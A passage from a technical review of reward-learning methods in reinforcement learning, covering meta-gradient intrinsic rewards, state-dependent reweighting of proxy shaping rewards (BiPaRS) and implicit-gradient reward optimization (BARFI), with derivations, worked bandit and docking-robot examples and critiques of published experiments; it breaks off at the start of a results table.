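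The second set of tests avoided this problem. It used five simulated bodies learning to move in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The learner was PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Zheng and colleagues used the same coefficients for all five tasks and tuned only the competing survival bonus to each task. To make the true reward less frequent, they gave it as an accumulated sum every 20 steps. Over ten random seeds of a million steps each, PPO did better with the learned reward than without it in four tasks, and worse in Ant.

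They also trained policies on the learned reward alone, so that the true reward affected the policy only through the outer loop. These policies did about as well as those trained on the mixture in three of the five tasks, worse in Hopper and better in HalfCheetah. This is better evidence than the Atari results that the learned reward contains information about the task, because a survival bonus alone would not reward the simulated robot for moving forward.

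Holding rewards back for 20 steps makes learning only slightly harder, though. A 1,000-step episode still delivers reward 50 times, and the undiscounted total is the same as without the delay. Every episode therefore gives the outer loop some information about how good the policy is, whereas most of the docking robot's episodes give none.

Later work changed how the outer loop gets its gradient. Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, wrote out the full derivative and showed that LIRPG keeps only the part that passes through a single update. Their method avoids differentiating updates. It feeds weights from the reward network into the policy network and adds random noise to those weights while training the policy. The policy learns how to respond to a range of nearby rewards, and the outer loop can differentiate that response directly.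 A penalty keeps the sum of learned rewards over a stretch of experience close to the sum of true rewards.

Zhang and colleagues' method reached higher final returns than both LIRPG and PPO on unmodified MuJoCo tasks, with five trials each. On several tasks it was behind during the first half of training. They also tried potential-based shaping and found no measurable effect on final performance.

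LIRPG also works only with policy-gradient learners, because its formula contains the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) introduces EXPLORS, a method that removes this restriction. It starts from a meta-gradient like LIRPG's, then replaces the real learner with a simplified one that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The update then doesn't need the policy's gradient, so it works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. However, the outer loop now predicts how the simplified learner would respond to a reward, and the real learner may respond differently.

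On the theoretical side, *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) also treats the reward parameters as the outer variable. Its derivation corrects for the distance between the agent's actual policy and the softmax policy implied by its action values.

### Learning one reward across many lifetimes

LIRPG learns and uses its reward in the same training run, so if the reward takes most of the run to learn, the agent has little time to benefit from it. The alternative is to learn one reward function over many related tasks and then give it to new agents. This takes far more experience in advance, but successes in one task can help an agent in another.

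In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng and colleagues learned an intrinsic reward function that maximizes the true reward an agent collects over its *lifetime*, meaning all the episodes from a random initial policy to the end of training. Each lifetime starts with a new task and a new policy, and only the reward function carries over. The reward function is a recurrent network, so its output can depend on everything that has happened in the lifetime so far. For example, it can reward the agent for visiting a room the first time and stop rewarding such visits once the agent has found the goal elsewhere.

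A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through. Zheng and colleagues differentiated through only five and trained a second network to predict the true reward over the rest of the lifetime. If that prediction is good, the method can credit a change in the reward function for benefits that arrive much later.

One of their tasks shows how maximizing lifetime return differs from maximizing the return of a single episode. A small room contains three objects, and touching one ends the episode. At the start of each lifetime, the simulator draws the value of object A between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. These values stay fixed for 50 episodes. To maximize its expected return in a single episode, an agent that knows only these ranges should go to C, which is worth 0.25 on average, while A averages zero. But an agent that tries both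 A and C and then keeps to the better one earns about 0.40 per episode after the two trials. Its lifetime total is about 19 points, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C.

The learned reward led new agents to nearly this strategy. It steered them first to A and C and then towards the better of the two, and kept them away from B throughout. When Zheng and colleagues replaced lifetime return with episode return as the outer objective, performance fell in this task and in two of the other three. Removing the reward network's memory of the lifetime also greatly reduced performance.

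The other tasks also required knowledge that a single episode cannot supply. In a set of four rooms with a hidden goal, the learned reward encouraged exploration only until the agent found the goal, whereas a conventional novelty bonus kept drawing the agent away from it afterwards. In another task, the agent needed a key, which gave no reward itself, to open any of three boxes. Agents trained on the true reward never learned to open one, while those trained on the learned reward explored almost optimally. When two objects swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap, which weakened the agent's preference for the object that had been worth more.

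These results average over 30 random seeds, a large number for this field, but the tasks are small grids and training the reward function took a lot of simulation. Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward function 200,000 times. For the three-object room, this took at least 256 million steps of experience to produce a reward for agents whose lifetimes last at most 500 steps. That can be worthwhile when a designer has a fast simulator and many agents to train, but 20 scored runs of a hospital robot would be too little data.

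Transferring a policy directly can be more efficient. RL², a recurrent policy trained across the same tasks, learned faster than agents that started from scratch with the learned reward, and ended up at about the same level. The learned reward was more portable, and still helped when Zheng and colleagues reversed the meaning of the movement actions or added diagonal moves, because it depended on changes of state rather than on actions. It also helped Q-learning agents, although it had been developed with a different learning algorithm.

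### Learning the reward without a meta-gradient

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, dropped the derivative of the policy update. They treated the reward function as an agent whose actions are the rewards it gives the learner, and trained it to maximize the true return over the learner's lifetime. They used PPO to train both this outer agent and the inner policy. Training the outer agent doesn't require a model of how its rewards change the policy, so the inner learner can be any algorithm, including a non-differentiable one. But the outer agent must learn by trial and error what a meta-gradient would calculate, and its learning signal can be noisier.

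Pappalardo and colleagues ran their experiments in MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. For each of three tasks (reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button), they trained the outer agent on 50 variations with different goal or object positions and tested it on 50 others. Each new policy had only eight episodes, or 4,000 steps, to learn. Policies trained on the learned reward succeeded more often than those trained on MetaWorld's hand-designed dense reward, while those trained on a sparse success reward made almost no progress. The learned reward worked as well on the new variations as on the old ones. Because the experiments needed so much computation, they used only three random seeds for the learned reward and five for the others.

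In a further experiment, the outer agent trained on ten kinds of task and was then tested on five new ones. Its rewards still improved the randomly initialized policies, but success rates were considerably lower than on the training tasks. The 2025 review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* warns that meta-learned weights can even do harm on tasks unlike those they were learned on.

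During testing in this study, the learned reward function received only a signal of whether the arm had succeeded, but during meta-training the outer loop maximized the hand-designed dense reward. The experiment therefore shows that an outer loop with plentiful feedback can produce a reward that works when feedback is scarce. It doesn't show that an outer loop can learn from scarce feedback, which Pappalardo and colleagues name as a next step. Since the dense reward is itself a proxy for success, an error in it would pass into the learned reward, and nothing in the outer loop's objective would correct it.

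### Misleading proxies and rare successes

None of these experiments added a misleading proxy to the reward, so none tested whether the outer loop would remove one. A learned reward could in principle cancel a bad proxy by taking the opposite value, but only as far as its range allows. In LIRPG, the network's output lies between −1 and 1, and the largest coefficient on the Atari games was 0.05, so the learned reward there could add or subtract at most 0.05 per step.

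Suppose the docking robot uses LIRPG with that coefficient, on top of a fixed approach bonus. The learned reward can subtract 0.05 for each retreat and another 0.05 for each approach, which is enough to make shuttling unattractive if the bonus is 0.1. If the bonus is 0.2, then even with both penalties, a robot one step from the dock gets a return of about 5 from shuttling forever and at most 1.25 from docking, so no setting of $\eta$ can make docking optimal. A larger coefficient would let the learned reward cancel more of the proxy, but could also mislead the policy more if the outer loop learns the wrong reward.

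Rare success causes a different failure. In a batch without any true reward, the basic LIRPG update for $\eta$ is zero, but the policy keeps training on the current intrinsic reward, which at the start is the output of a randomly initialized network. In the MuJoCo tests, the true reward arrived regularly, which prevented this. The published tests did not include errors in the recorded reward either. In the three-object room, for example, the objects' values vary randomly between lifetimes, but the agent always receives exactly the value of the object it touches.

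*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) deals with rare rewards by separating exploration from the base policy, which is the one the designer wants. It trains several exploratory policies, each on its own intrinsic reward, and computes the gradient of each one's true return with respect to its parameters. It then passes those gradients back through the exploratory updates to the base policy. The base policy can therefore improve before it has found any true reward itself, as long as at least one exploratory policy has found some.

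## Can a given shaping reward be reweighted, ignored or reversed state by state?

Designers often already have a proxy reward and distrust only parts of it. Learning where the proxy is right may then take less data than learning an intrinsic reward from scratch. In 2020, Hu and colleagues published a method for this, called BiPaRS ("bi-level optimization of parameterized reward shaping"), and tested it with proxies that they had deliberately made bad.

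The agent trains on $r + w_\eta(s,a)\,f(s,a)$, where $f$ is the proxy reward and $w_\eta$ is a small neural network that outputs a weight for each state and action. The weight can be large, zero or negative, so the network can strengthen the proxy in one state, ignore it in another and reverse it in a third. An earlier method, automatic successive reinforcement learning, also learned weights on several proxies, but it required the weights to add up to one, so it could not turn all the proxies off.

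### The gradient theorem

Hu and colleagues prove that the gradient of true return with respect to the weight parameters is

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla_\eta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected true return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy. This is the ordinary policy gradient with $\eta$ in place of $\theta$. The proxy does not appear in it, because the proxy affects true return only through the policy.

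The proof starts from the value of a state, which is the average of its action values under the policy. Each action value is the true reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Neither the true reward nor the transition probabilities depend on $\eta$, so differentiating leaves two terms, one for the change in the policy at this state and one for the change in the next state's value. Repeating this expansion for each later state in the episode gives the formula.

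The theorem assumes that the policy has a derivative with respect to $\eta$. Hu and colleagues consider this reasonable, since the policy results from training with those weights. But the assumption fails if the inner loop finds the exact optimum. In the three-action bandit, the best policy for the combined reward switches from the first action to the second when the proxy's weight passes 0.005, and true return drops abruptly from 0.02 to 0.015. At a weight of 0.1 the derivative is zero, so a gradient step in the outer loop would not reduce the weight.

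At exactly 0.005, both actions are optimal for the combined reward but differ in true return, so the outer objective has no single value. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the problem is well defined only if the inner loop has a unique optimal policy or all its optimal policies have the same true return. Otherwise the designer has to add a rule for choosing among them. A partly trained softmax policy changes smoothly with the weight, so that requirement is easier to accept for the policies agents have in practice.

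The theorem doesn't provide a way to calculate the derivative, even where it exists. The policy depends on $\eta$ through the whole training history, so Hu and colleagues propose three approximations.

### Three approximations

*Explicit mapping* gives the policy network the current weights as an extra input. The chain rule then splits the unknown derivative into two that are easy to compute:

$$\nabla_\eta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_w \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, w)\; \nabla_\eta w_\eta(s).$$

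This measures how the network's output responds to a different input, whereas the theorem concerns how training on a different reward would change the policy. The two agree only if the network has learned the right response to its weight input. It has little chance to learn this, because at any moment each state comes with only one set of weights. Zhang and colleagues' method for intrinsic rewards avoids this problem by adding noise to a similar input.

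*Meta-gradient learning* is the one-step derivative from earlier. Written out naively, it needs a matrix with one row per policy parameter and one column per weight parameter. Hu and colleagues avoid this by changing the order of multiplication:

$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \alpha \sum_i \big[\nabla J(\theta') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\big] \sum_t \gamma^t f(s_i^t,a_i^t)\,\nabla_\eta w_\eta(s_i^t,a_i^t).$$

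The bracket is a single number for each sampled action. If making that action more likely would raise true return, the number is positive and the update raises the weights on the positive proxy rewards that followed the action.

*Incremental meta-gradient learning* also tracks how $\eta$ influenced the old parameters. If $H$ is the derivative of the policy parameters with respect to $\eta$, each update changes it to

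$$H' = \Big(I + \alpha \sum_i \tilde Q_i\, \nabla^2_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\Big) H + \alpha \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\, \nabla_\eta \tilde Q_i ,$$

with $\tilde Q_i$ the combined return that followed sample $i$. This has the same form as Xu and colleagues' full expression. It is still an approximation, because $\nabla_\eta \tilde Q_i$ includes the changed weights along the recorded steps but leaves out the different steps that a changed policy would have taken.

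| Approximation | How $\eta$ reaches the policy | Main omission | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit mapping | Weights as an input to the policy | Effect of training on a different reward | $O(m)$ |
| Meta-gradient | The latest policy update | All earlier updates | $O(N(n+m))$ |
| Incremental meta-gradient | All updates so far | Different states that a changed policy would visit | $O(Nn^3)$ |

$n$ is the number of policy parameters, $m$ the number of weight parameters and $N$ the number of samples. In the smallest task, the policy network has about 130 parameters and the weight network about 240, so for each sample $n+m$ is about 370, while $n^3$ is about 2.2 million. Hu and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the computation in the incremental version: approximate the second derivatives, use a small policy network, or drop the second-derivative term. Without that term, $H$ is the sum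 of all past one-step effects, so an effect from the start of training counts as much as one from the latest update.

In all three versions, the agent updates the policy on the combined reward, then runs the new policy in the original task and uses those episodes to update the weights. This takes more episodes than LIRPG but avoids its correlated errors. Hu and colleagues also derive a version for policies that output a single action instead of probabilities. In this version, the weights must also be an input to the value network, because sampled returns alone don't show how a slightly different action would have changed the combined return.

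### A helpful proxy in cartpole

The first experiments use cartpole, a standard task where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. The true reward is −1 if the pole falls and zero otherwise. The shaping reward is 0.1 whenever the agent pushes towards the side on which the pole is leaning, which tends to straighten it. The weights on the shaping reward start at 1, and PPO trains the policy. Each run lasted 1.2 million steps, with an update every 20,000 steps, and Hu and colleagues averaged the results of 20 runs per method.

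They call this a sparse-reward task, and few steps do give a reward. But an untrained agent drops the pole in almost every episode, and with a discount factor of 0.999, a later fall gives a higher return, about −0.86 at step 150 compared with about −0.98 at step 20. Most early episodes therefore contain information about how good the policy is, unlike those of the docking robot.

In the version where the agent chooses between two fixed forces, plain PPO levelled off at about 170 steps, while every method that used the proxy came close to 200. In the version where the agent could choose any force, plain PPO did nearly as well as the rest. The average weight in that version rose from 1 to about 1.5 with the meta-gradient and to about 1.8 with its incremental variant. Explicit mapping also raised the average weight.

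The rise shows that the outer loop moved the weight in the right direction. It matters less for performance, because adding the shaping reward with a fixed weight of 1 also came close to the maximum.

### Harmful and random proxies

In the next test, the proxy penalized the agent by 0.1 whenever it reduced the pole's lean. Plain addition did poorly throughout. With continuous forces, explicit mapping eventually reached about 130 steps, and the two meta-gradient versions reached about 180, close to PPO without a proxy. With two fixed forces, the meta-gradient versions did better than PPO without a proxy.

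All three methods learned negative weights, which turn the penalty for straightening the pole into a reward. A weight of −1 would have roughly recovered the helpful proxy of the first experiment. The learned weights fell much lower, and the axes of Hu and colleagues' plots extend to −40 for continuous forces and −100 for fixed ones. At −50, each straightening push receives a reward of 5, while dropping the pole receives a penalty of only 1, so the agent is in effect training on the reversed proxy alone. The one-step derivative barely depends on the current weight and stays negative for as long as following the reversed proxy raises true return, so it does not stop the weight at −1.

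The cartpole tests show that Hu and colleagues' method can raise the weight of a good proxy and reverse a bad one, but not that a single setting can do both. According to the appendix, they updated the weight network with a learning rate of 0.00001 for the helpful proxy and 0.0005, which is 50 times higher, for the harmful and random ones. They used the higher rate so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. A designer who doesn't know whether a proxy is good cannot choose the learning rate that way.

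Hu and colleagues also used the weight networks from this test, without further changes, to train new policies from scratch. These policies learned faster than the original ones and ended up better than plain PPO. This would be expected if the networks had made the proxy helpful, because a new policy benefits from the reversed proxy from its first step, while the original policies had spent part of their training on the wrong reward.

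A third proxy was random, with values between −1 and 1. Reversing it would give another random proxy, so the weights should ideally go to zero. With continuous forces, explicit mapping did best, reaching about 170 steps. With fixed forces, all three versions reached about 150. Both results were better than plain addition, but 150 is below the 170 steps PPO had reached with no proxy. Hu and colleagues claim that their methods can "ignore unbeneficial shaping rewards", and this test supports that claim only in part. They did not report the weights, so the shortfall could mean that the weights stayed too large or fell too late.

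The other comparison method in these tests was dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), which converts an arbitrary proxy into a learned potential. With the harmful proxy, it did as badly as plain addition, which is surprising for a potential-based method. The cause is an error in DPBA that Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) identified in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. Because DPBA's potential $\Phi_t(s,a)$ changes during training and depends on the action, the agent has to add the current potential back before it ranks the actions. DPBA adds back only the initial potential, which is zero, so the proxy can still change which action ranks highest.

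A conference reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper raised this problem and suggested comparing BiPaRS with ordinary potential-based shaping instead. Beating DPBA on a harmful proxy is weak evidence of how BiPaRS compares with a sound potential-based method.

### What a negative weight can do

Another reviewer objected to the word "harmful", because the proxy contained a useful signal and only needed inverting. The test was easy in that respect, since a proxy that is wrong everywhere is as informative as one that is right everywhere, once the agent knows which one it has.

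Misleading proxies often point in the right direction, as the docking robot's approach bonus does. That bonus does damage only because the robot can collect it repeatedly, and reversing it would also mislead the robot. Suppose the robot starts 20 steps from the dock and the bonus has a weight of −0.1, so that every step towards the dock brings a penalty of 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, going to the dock brings about 1.82 in penalties and 0.83 in reward, so the best policy is to stay away. Even if the weight can vary by state, it should be close to zero in all of them, because the robot could shuttle back and forth wherever the bonus remained large.

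Reversal is less damaging in the bandit, but not much use either. A negative weight on the second action can never make that action optimal, so the first action stays the best. At the uniform policy, however, the reversed proxy raises the preference for the useless third action as much as for the first. Reversal helps only if the actions the proxy discourages are better on average than those it rewards.

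The same reviewer thought the method was most promising for using proxies that are roughly right, such as the speed of a simulated robot's torso or the height of its head. A designer can switch off a proxy known to be bad. Hu and colleagues did not run an experiment with roughly right proxies, but they added two other experiments that the reviewer asked for.

### One weight or many

The reviewer noticed that a single number might have been enough in all the tests, so Hu and colleagues replaced the weight network with one learned scalar and repeated the continuous cartpole tests with the helpful and the harmful proxy. With both proxies, learning was better and faster with the single weight than with any of the three BiPaRS versions. The weight networks had learned to output nearly the same value in every state.

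This is to be expected when the proxy is equally good everywhere, because a single weight is learned from all the data. Suppose the states fall into 100 equally common groups, and in each group the derivative of true return with respect to the weight has the same mean $g$ and an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$. With a separate weight for each group, the signal-to-noise ratio is $g/\sigma$. With a shared weight, the signals add up to $100g$ but the errors only to $10\sigma$, so the ratio is ten times higher. Separate weights would need 100 times as much data to reach the same precision. A neural network lies in between, since it generalizes across similar states but still has to learn from data that the same weight suits them all.

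Hu and colleagues then made the proxy good in half of the states and bad in the other half. A push that straightened the pole received 0.1 when the pole leaned right and -0.1 when it leaned left. The BiPaRS versions now did best, and the single weight did worse than it had with the uniform proxies. More data would not have helped the single weight. If 50 groups have a derivative of $g$ and 50 have $-g$, the sum is zero, so the outer loop does not move the shared weight. Any weight other than zero also rewards the wrong push on one side.

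A perfect correction would need a positive weight when the pole leans right and a negative one when it leans left. Hu and colleagues published a map of the weights that explicit mapping learned in 100 states, varying the cart's position and the pole's angle to both sides and holding the two velocities fixed. They conclude from the variation in the map that the method learned state-dependent weights. But the map's colour scale, as printed in the conference paper, is marked only at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so in these states, at least, the method seems to have strengthened and weakened the proxy without reversing it. When the pole leans left, the agent would then still lose reward for straightening it, though a smaller weight would reduce the loss.

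The choice between one weight and many depends on how much the proxy's quality varies between states, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance. A compromise is to learn one weight for each of a few regions that the designer has reason to distinguish, such as left and right. In this test, two weights would have been enough, and each could have been learned from half of the data.

### Torque penalties in MuJoCo

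The larger tests used five of the simulated bodies in MuJoCo: Swimmer, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The true reward was the simulator's standard one, which the agent gets at every step, so the outer loop had plenty of information. The proxy was

$$f(s,a) = c\,\Big(0.25 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} |a_i|\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is the torque at joint $i$, $L$ is the number of joints, and $c$ is a constant between 10 and 100 that brings the proxy to the scale of the true reward. It penalizes an average torque above 0.25, which probably prevents the best movement. Hu and colleagues ran each method ten times, for 3.2 million steps, or 4.8 million for Walker2d. They started the weights at 1 and limited them to between −1 and 1, so the outer loop could only keep the proxy as it was or weaken it, down to a full reversal.

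The clearest result came from Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the two meta-gradient versions earned far more true reward than plain addition or DPBA, and somewhat more than explicit mapping. In the meta-gradient runs, the average torque first fell and then rose again, as if the agent had followed the proxy at first and later stopped. The torque also rose in Walker2d, while in Swimmer and HalfCheetah it still fell, but more slowly. These curves suggest that the weights went down, but Hu and colleagues plotted only the torque, not the weights.

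The comparison lacks a run of PPO without the proxy. Plain addition keeps the proxy's weight at 1, so beating it shows that reducing the proxy's influence helped, but not whether learned weights are better than no proxy. A designer who suspected the torque penalty was harmful could just remove it.

Hu and colleagues took the proxy from work on reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), where low torque is a safety limit that the agent should respect even if it earns less reward. They compared their method with RCPO, although RCPO solves a different problem. A reviewer of their paper asked whether a higher reward was desirable if the agent got it by violating the limit. The outer loop optimizes only the true reward, so if safety appears only in the proxy, learning the weights may remove the agent's incentive to respect the limit.

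The experiments give little reason to prefer the approximation that needs the most computation. On cartpole with the harmful proxy, the incremental version did about as well as the simple meta-gradient, and both did better than explicit mapping. For Humanoid, which has many more inputs than the other tasks, Hu and colleagues had to drop the second-derivative term and shrink the policy network from three layers of 64 units to two layers of 32. The Humanoid result is therefore for a different algorithm with a smaller policy.

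### Weights that preserve the optimal policy

BiPaRS does not guarantee that its weights leave the optimal policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma compared 21 additive shaping methods and found none that both chose its shaping reward by measured return and preserved the optimal policy exactly. He stresses that this finding describes the methods he reviewed and does not prove that the combination is impossible. He thinks the most promising way to get both is to restrict what the agent learns to a form known to preserve the optimal policy.

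If the proxy comes from a potential $\Phi$, its weight can change over time and still keep the policy-invariance guarantee, provided each potential is multiplied by the weight in force at that moment. The agent then adds $\gamma\, w_{k+1}\Phi(s') - w_k \Phi(s)$ to its reward. A fixed weight that depends on the state also keeps the guarantee if it goes inside the difference, as $\gamma\, w(s')\Phi(s') - w(s)\Phi(s)$, because $w(s)\Phi(s)$ is itself a potential. Neither form helps with a proxy such as the torque penalty, which does not come from a potential.

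Behboudian and colleagues tried to repair DPBA for arbitrary proxies by adding the missing correction. The repaired method preserved the optimal policy, but good advice no longer sped up learning. They then proposed a simpler method, *policy invariant explicit shaping*, which pushes the policy towards the advice at the start of training and gradually reduces the push to zero. In their experiments it sped up learning when the advice was good and still reached the optimal policy when the advice was misleading. Because the schedule is fixed, the method doesn't need true returns to decide when to stop using a proxy. The designer still has to choose how fast the push fades, and a misleading proxy can waste a good deal of training before the push is gone.

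## What changes if the policy trains for longer before the weight is updated?

In the three-action bandit, the one-step gradient raised the proxy's weight past the harmful threshold because it measured the effect on a policy that had barely trained. An outer loop could instead let the policy train until it stops changing, then compute how a small change in the weight would change the final policy. Differentiating through every update takes memory that grows with the length of training. *Implicit gradients* avoid this because they use only the final policy.

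### Differentiating a converged policy

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use implicit gradients in a method called BARFI ("behavior alignment reward function's implicit optimization"). The calculation is short for a single shaping weight $w$. Training on $r + wf$ stops at a policy $\theta^*$ where the gradient of the combined objective is zero:

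$$\nabla J(\theta^*) + w\,\nabla P(\theta^*) = 0.$$

If the weight changes slightly, the policy must move so that the equation still holds. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives

$$\nabla P + H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dw} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{dw} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla P .$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian* of $J + wP$, the matrix of its second derivatives. The chain rule then gives the implicit gradient,

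$$\frac{dJ}{dw} = -\,\nabla J \cdot H^{-1}\,\nabla P .$$

The one-step formula has the step size $\alpha$ in place of $-H^{-1}$. The inverse Hessian gives more influence to directions in which the combined objective is nearly flat, because the policy must move far along them before the gradient returns to zero.

This formula has a surprising consequence. Since $\nabla J = -w\nabla P$ at convergence, it becomes

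$$\frac{dJ}{dw} = w\;\nabla P \cdot H^{-1}\,\nabla P .$$

At a strict local maximum of the combined objective, $H$ is negative definite, so this derivative is never positive when $w$ is positive. The outer loop can therefore only lower the proxy's weight towards zero, however good the proxy is. This fits the earlier observation that a perfect inner loop needs no shaping reward. The main benefit of a good proxy is faster learning, which the implicit gradient doesn't measure because it depends only on where training ends.

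An implicit-gradient method will therefore keep a proxy only if something else in the inner loop limits the policy or if the outer objective rewards easy learning in some way, and both conditions hold in BARFI.

### The bandit after convergence

If the inner loop finds the exact optimum, the outer loop has no slope to follow, because true return in the bandit is flat on either side of the drop at a weight of 0.005. Gupta and colleagues plot return against the learned rewards in a similar bandit and show flat areas separated by sudden drops. They get a smooth slope by penalizing the squared size of the policy parameters during training.

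An entropy bonus has the same effect and is easier to calculate. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and a multiplier called the temperature, $\tau$, sets the size of the bonus. If $p_i$ is again the success rate of action $i$ and $f_i$ its proxy reward, the best policy for the combined reward plus the bonus is

$$\pi_i \propto \exp\!\big((p_i + w f_i)/\tau\big).$$

As $w$ increases, the probability of action $i$ changes at the rate $\pi_i(f_i - P)/\tau$. Multiplying by the success rates and adding up gives

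$$\frac{dJ}{dw} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i \pi_i\, p_i\,(f_i - P) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(p, f)}{\tau}.$$

The covariance weights each action by how often the policy chooses it, and it is positive if actions with a high proxy reward also tend to have a high true reward.

At a temperature of 0.01 and a weight of zero, the converged policy picks the three actions with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Its true return is 0.0167, the covariance is about −0.00059 and the derivative is about −0.059. The weight therefore falls, whereas the one-step rule, starting from the uniform policy, raised it. The difference arises because the converged policy mostly avoids the useless third action, so its average return is higher than the second action's success rate of 0.015.

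The outer loop gets the correct sign here because it evaluates the proxy only after the policy has converged. The inverse Hessian is not the cause, since the one-step inner product at the same converged policy is also negative, at about −0.00048.

The answer also depends on the temperature, as the table shows.

| Temperature | True return at $w=0$ | Derivative at $w=0$ | At $w=0.005$ | At $w=0.1$ |
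|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0148 | +0.0044 | +0.0046 | +0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.0167 | −0.059 | −0.065 | −0.00002 |
| 0.001 | 0.0200 | −0.033 | −1.25 | 0 |

At a temperature of 0.02, the derivative is positive at every weight. The entropy bonus keeps so much probability on the third action that the average return stays below 0.015, and a strong push towards the second action raises that return. The outer loop would increase the weight without limit and end with an agent that always picks the second action. The derivative changes sign at a temperature of about 0.018. A designer who adds an entropy bonus to get a usable gradient can also make a misleading proxy look helpful.

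At a lower temperature, the derivative has the correct sign, but its size varies much more with the weight. At a temperature of 0.001, it is large near the threshold and too small to measure at a weight of 0.1. Even at a temperature of 0.01, it is more than 2,000 times smaller at a weight of 0.1 than at a weight of zero. If the designer starts with a badly misleading weight, the outer loop has almost no gradient to reduce it.

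### BARFI's learned reward and discount factor

BARFI learns more than a weight on the proxy. In most of the experiments, the inner loop trains on

$$r_\eta(s,a) = b_\eta(s) + u_\eta(s)\,r(s,a) + w_\eta(s)\,f(s,a),$$

where $b_\eta$ is a new reward for each state, $u_\eta$ is a weight on the true reward and $w_\eta$ is the weight on the proxy. The weight on the true reward would help in the bandit, since doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the converged policy as halving the temperature.

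BARFI also learns the discount factor $\gamma'$ that the inner loop uses. The outer loop maximizes

$$J\big(\theta^*(\eta,\gamma')\big) - \lambda\gamma' ,$$

with $\lambda$ a positive constant. Gupta and colleagues added the second term because many different reward functions can lead to the same final policy, including ones that ignore the proxy, and some are much easier to learn from than others. An agent with a low discount factor attends mainly to immediate rewards. It can earn a high true return only if the learned reward indicates straight away which actions are good. They point out that frequent rewards aren't sufficient for this: a reward of −1 on every step before the goal is frequent, but gives no information about where the goal is.

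For the docking robot, the discount factor $\gamma'$ alone can determine whether the approach bonus is misleading. One step from the dock, finishing is worth $1 + w$ and shuttling forever is worth $w\gamma'/(1-\gamma'^2)$. Lowering $\gamma'$ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the weight above which shuttling is better from about 0.02 to about 0.27, and below a $\gamma'$ of about 0.62, docking is better at any positive weight. BARFI could therefore fix the robot's behaviour by lowering the discount factor without changing the weight on the bonus, so a good true return under BARFI doesn't prove that the weight went down.

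The learned reward may also compensate for faults in the learner. Most policy-gradient implementations omit a discount term from the exact gradient, and Gupta and colleagues prove that some learned reward would make the inexact update equal to the exact one. However, that reward depends on the current policy, so the outer loop would have to relearn it after each policy update.

### What BARFI does in practice

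The algorithm alternates between the two loops as follows.

1. During a warm-up period, the agent collects episodes and trains on the plain sum of true and proxy reward. The warm-up lasted 150 episodes in two of the four test environments, and 50 and 30 in the others.

2. The current policy runs for three new episodes, which supply the estimate of $\nabla J$.

3. Stored episodes supply the estimate of how the policy would respond to a change in the reward. The agent multiplies the two estimates and updates the reward parameters and the discount factor.

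4. The agent makes 15 policy updates on stored episodes, using the new reward, and returns to step 2.

Fifteen policy updates only approximate training to convergence. Each inner loop starts from the previous policy, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a small change in the reward should move the converged policy only a little. They acknowledge the approximation and note that its error is bounded if the inner loop ends close enough to the optimum.

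The inverse Hessian requires a second approximation. For a policy with $d$ parameters, inverting the matrix takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. BARFI uses a Neumann series, which extends the formula for a geometric sum to matrices. For a number, $1/0.5 = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. For the positive definite matrix $M = -H$, with a small enough constant $\kappa$,

$$M^{-1} = \kappa \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (I - \kappa M)^i .$$

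The algorithm repeatedly multiplies a vector by $M$ without having to store $M$. Automatic differentiation can do each multiplication in time proportional to $d$.

In all four environments, the best settings used the first six terms of this series. Those terms describe the effect of six policy updates of size $\kappa$, starting from the converged policy. They recover 47% of the exact response in a direction where the curvature is a tenth of $1/\kappa$, but only 6% where it is a hundredth. The series is therefore least accurate in the flat directions, where the policy would eventually move furthest. BARFI trains the policy for longer before updating the reward, but its reward gradient may still account for only a few further policy updates, so short-horizon bias remains possible.

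### Results with aligned and misaligned proxies

Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with two other ways of using a proxy in environments where they could choose proxies of known quality. In CartPole, with episodes of up to 500 steps, they first tuned a conventional controller that solves the task. The aligned proxy gives 5 for choosing the controller's action and −1 for choosing the other. The misaligned proxy has the opposite signs.

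In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to reach the top of a hill. The true reward is 1 at the top and 0 otherwise. The aligned proxy gives 1 for pushing in the direction of motion, which builds up speed. The partly aligned proxy rewards speed itself. The table shows the true returns.

| Environment and proxy | BARFI | Plain addition | Potential-based form |
|---|---|---|---|
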